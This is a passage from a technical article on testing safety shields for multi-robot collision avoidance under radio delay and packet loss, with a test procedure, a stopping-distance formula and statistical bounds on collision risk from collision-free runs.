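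A central computer removes other faults because it calculates both robots' constraints from the same snapshot. The robots cannot disagree about their distance, their responsibility shares or which of them has gone silent, and one-way loss between them cannot occur. Central control is also common outside laboratories. Fraunhofer IIS, a German research institute working on a mesh radio for drones, wrote in 2026 that operators generally still control groups of drones centrally through the mobile phone network. The safety record of those deployments therefore provides little evidence about shields that rely on messages between robots.

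A robust design can also hide a communication fault. *Crazyswarm*, a system for flying large groups of nano-quadcopters, stores each drone's full trajectory on board. If a radio packet is lost, the drone keeps following its trajectory and estimates its motion from its own inertial sensors until the next position update. This works well for a prepared show, but a collision-free flight would not show whether a shield that needs fresh neighbor data works.

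Motion capture is still useful for checking the robots' estimates against true values. Capelli and colleagues used it to calculate the true λ₂, which they compared with the values the robots had calculated from delayed data. A collision trial can compare true and estimated distances between robots in the same way. If the robots also need motion capture to navigate, each should receive only its own position and learn its neighbors' positions by radio. To check this, the team can switch off the radios during a slow run. If the robots still steer around each other, and have no sensors that detect neighbors, they are getting their neighbors' positions by another route.

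### A test procedure

The following steps find a shield's limits in simulation first, where collisions cost nothing.

1. **Record the data ages on the real network.** All robots should transmit at their normal rate, in the places where they will meet and alongside the usual traffic from cameras and other equipment.
2. **Replay the recorded ages in simulation.** The replay should keep the original order and keep all links synchronized. Drawing ages at random would break up bursts of losses and separate failures that happened together, such as when a shelf blocked several links.
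3. **Hold each measurement and its error until the next message arrives.** Errors that changed at every control step made the simulated swarm of Mikołajczyk and colleagues look much safer than it was.
4. **Raise delay and loss until the shield fails.** The designer can multiply the recorded ages by 1.5, 2 and 3, then lengthen the runs of losses, and finally do both. A run without delay shows whether delay is the cause of any failure.
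5. **Repeat the tests in narrow passages.** These should include a doorway with traffic from both sides, a robot that goes silent and a link that works in only one direction.
6. **Run the real robots with a separate stop system.** They should start slowly and with few robots, and reach the planned speed and density only after the measured separations match the simulation.

Step 4 gives a factor that a designer can compare with the network log. A shield that first fails when ages are three times as high as recorded can tolerate a day of poor radio conditions, but if it fails at 1.2 times, a few more robots on the same channel may be enough to cause a collision.

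The stop system must not depend on the data that the shield uses. It could use motion capture and its own radio link, and the robots should stop if that link fails. For the round robots of the crossing example, which touch at 0.8 m, suppose that each brakes at 2 m/s² and that the stop signal takes 0.1 s. Two robots closing at speed w then need the stop signal at a distance of

0.8 m + 0.1w + w²/8

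with w in meters per second. At the full closing speed of 1.41 m/s, this is 1.19 m. At 0.35 m/s, the speed the shield permits at the start of the example, it is 0.85 m. A fixed stopping distance would be either too short for fast encounters or so long that the stop system took over from the shield in ordinary traffic.

Each run should record more than whether the robots touched:

| Quantity | What it reveals |
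|---|---|
| Smallest true separation | How much of the margin was left |
| Shield interventions | Whether the run tested the shield at all |
| Steps with relaxed constraints | How often the safety proof did not apply |
| Deadlocks and time spent standing still | Whether the robots stayed safe only by not moving |
| Activations of the stop system | Encounters that the shield did not resolve in time |

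A run that the stop system had to interrupt counts as a failure even if nothing collided, as do the potential collisions in the MADER flights.

Robots that rarely meet will avoid collisions with any shield, so tests should also record when the shield intervenes. Krátký and colleagues recorded when the avoidance constraints were active on each real drone, which shows that the drones had something to avoid. In simulation, they also repeated a long test with avoidance switched off and compared the distances between drones. A scenario that produces no close encounters without a shield cannot show that the shield works.

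Separations between the real robots should also match those in a simulation that replays the ages from the same run. If the real separations are consistently smaller, the simulator leaves something out, such as brake lag, and the limit found in step 4 is too optimistic.

### What runs without a collision prove

Suppose each run has the same probability p of a collision, independently of the others. The probability of n runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is only 5%:

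p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all without a collision | 95% upper bound on the collision risk per run |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the true risk were 26% per run, ten clean runs would still happen about once in 20 attempts. For more than about 20 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the risk is close to 3/n, where n is the number of runs. The nine flights of Krátký and colleagues rule out only risks above 28% per flight at 95% confidence. The flights totaled about 41 s of flying between start and goal.

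For continuous operation without a collision, the upper bound on the collision rate is about three divided by the total time, if the risk stays constant. Krátký and colleagues also simulated ten drones for three hours, and the drones flew to more than 50,000 random goals without colliding. The upper bound for the team is still about one collision per hour, so a fleet at that rate could have 16 collisions in a 16-hour working day.

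The bound applies only to the conditions tested. Thirty runs in an open hall are weak evidence of how the shield will perform in a doorway. Runs that all start from the same positions are also not independent. If a designer changes the shield after a collision, the earlier collision-free runs don't count toward the new version's total. A collision that stays in the record raises the upper bound, to 15% for one collision in 30 runs.

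Few laboratories can do 3,000 runs with real robots, so most runs have to be simulated, and the hardware runs have to show that the simulation is accurate. The smallest separation between robots is useful for this check because every run provides one. Suppose two shields each complete ten runs with robots that touch at a separation of 0.8 m. The smallest separations range from 1.0 to 1.1 m with the first shield and from 0.81 to 1.6 m with the second. Both shields have the same 26% bound on collision probability, but the second came within a centimeter of a collision.
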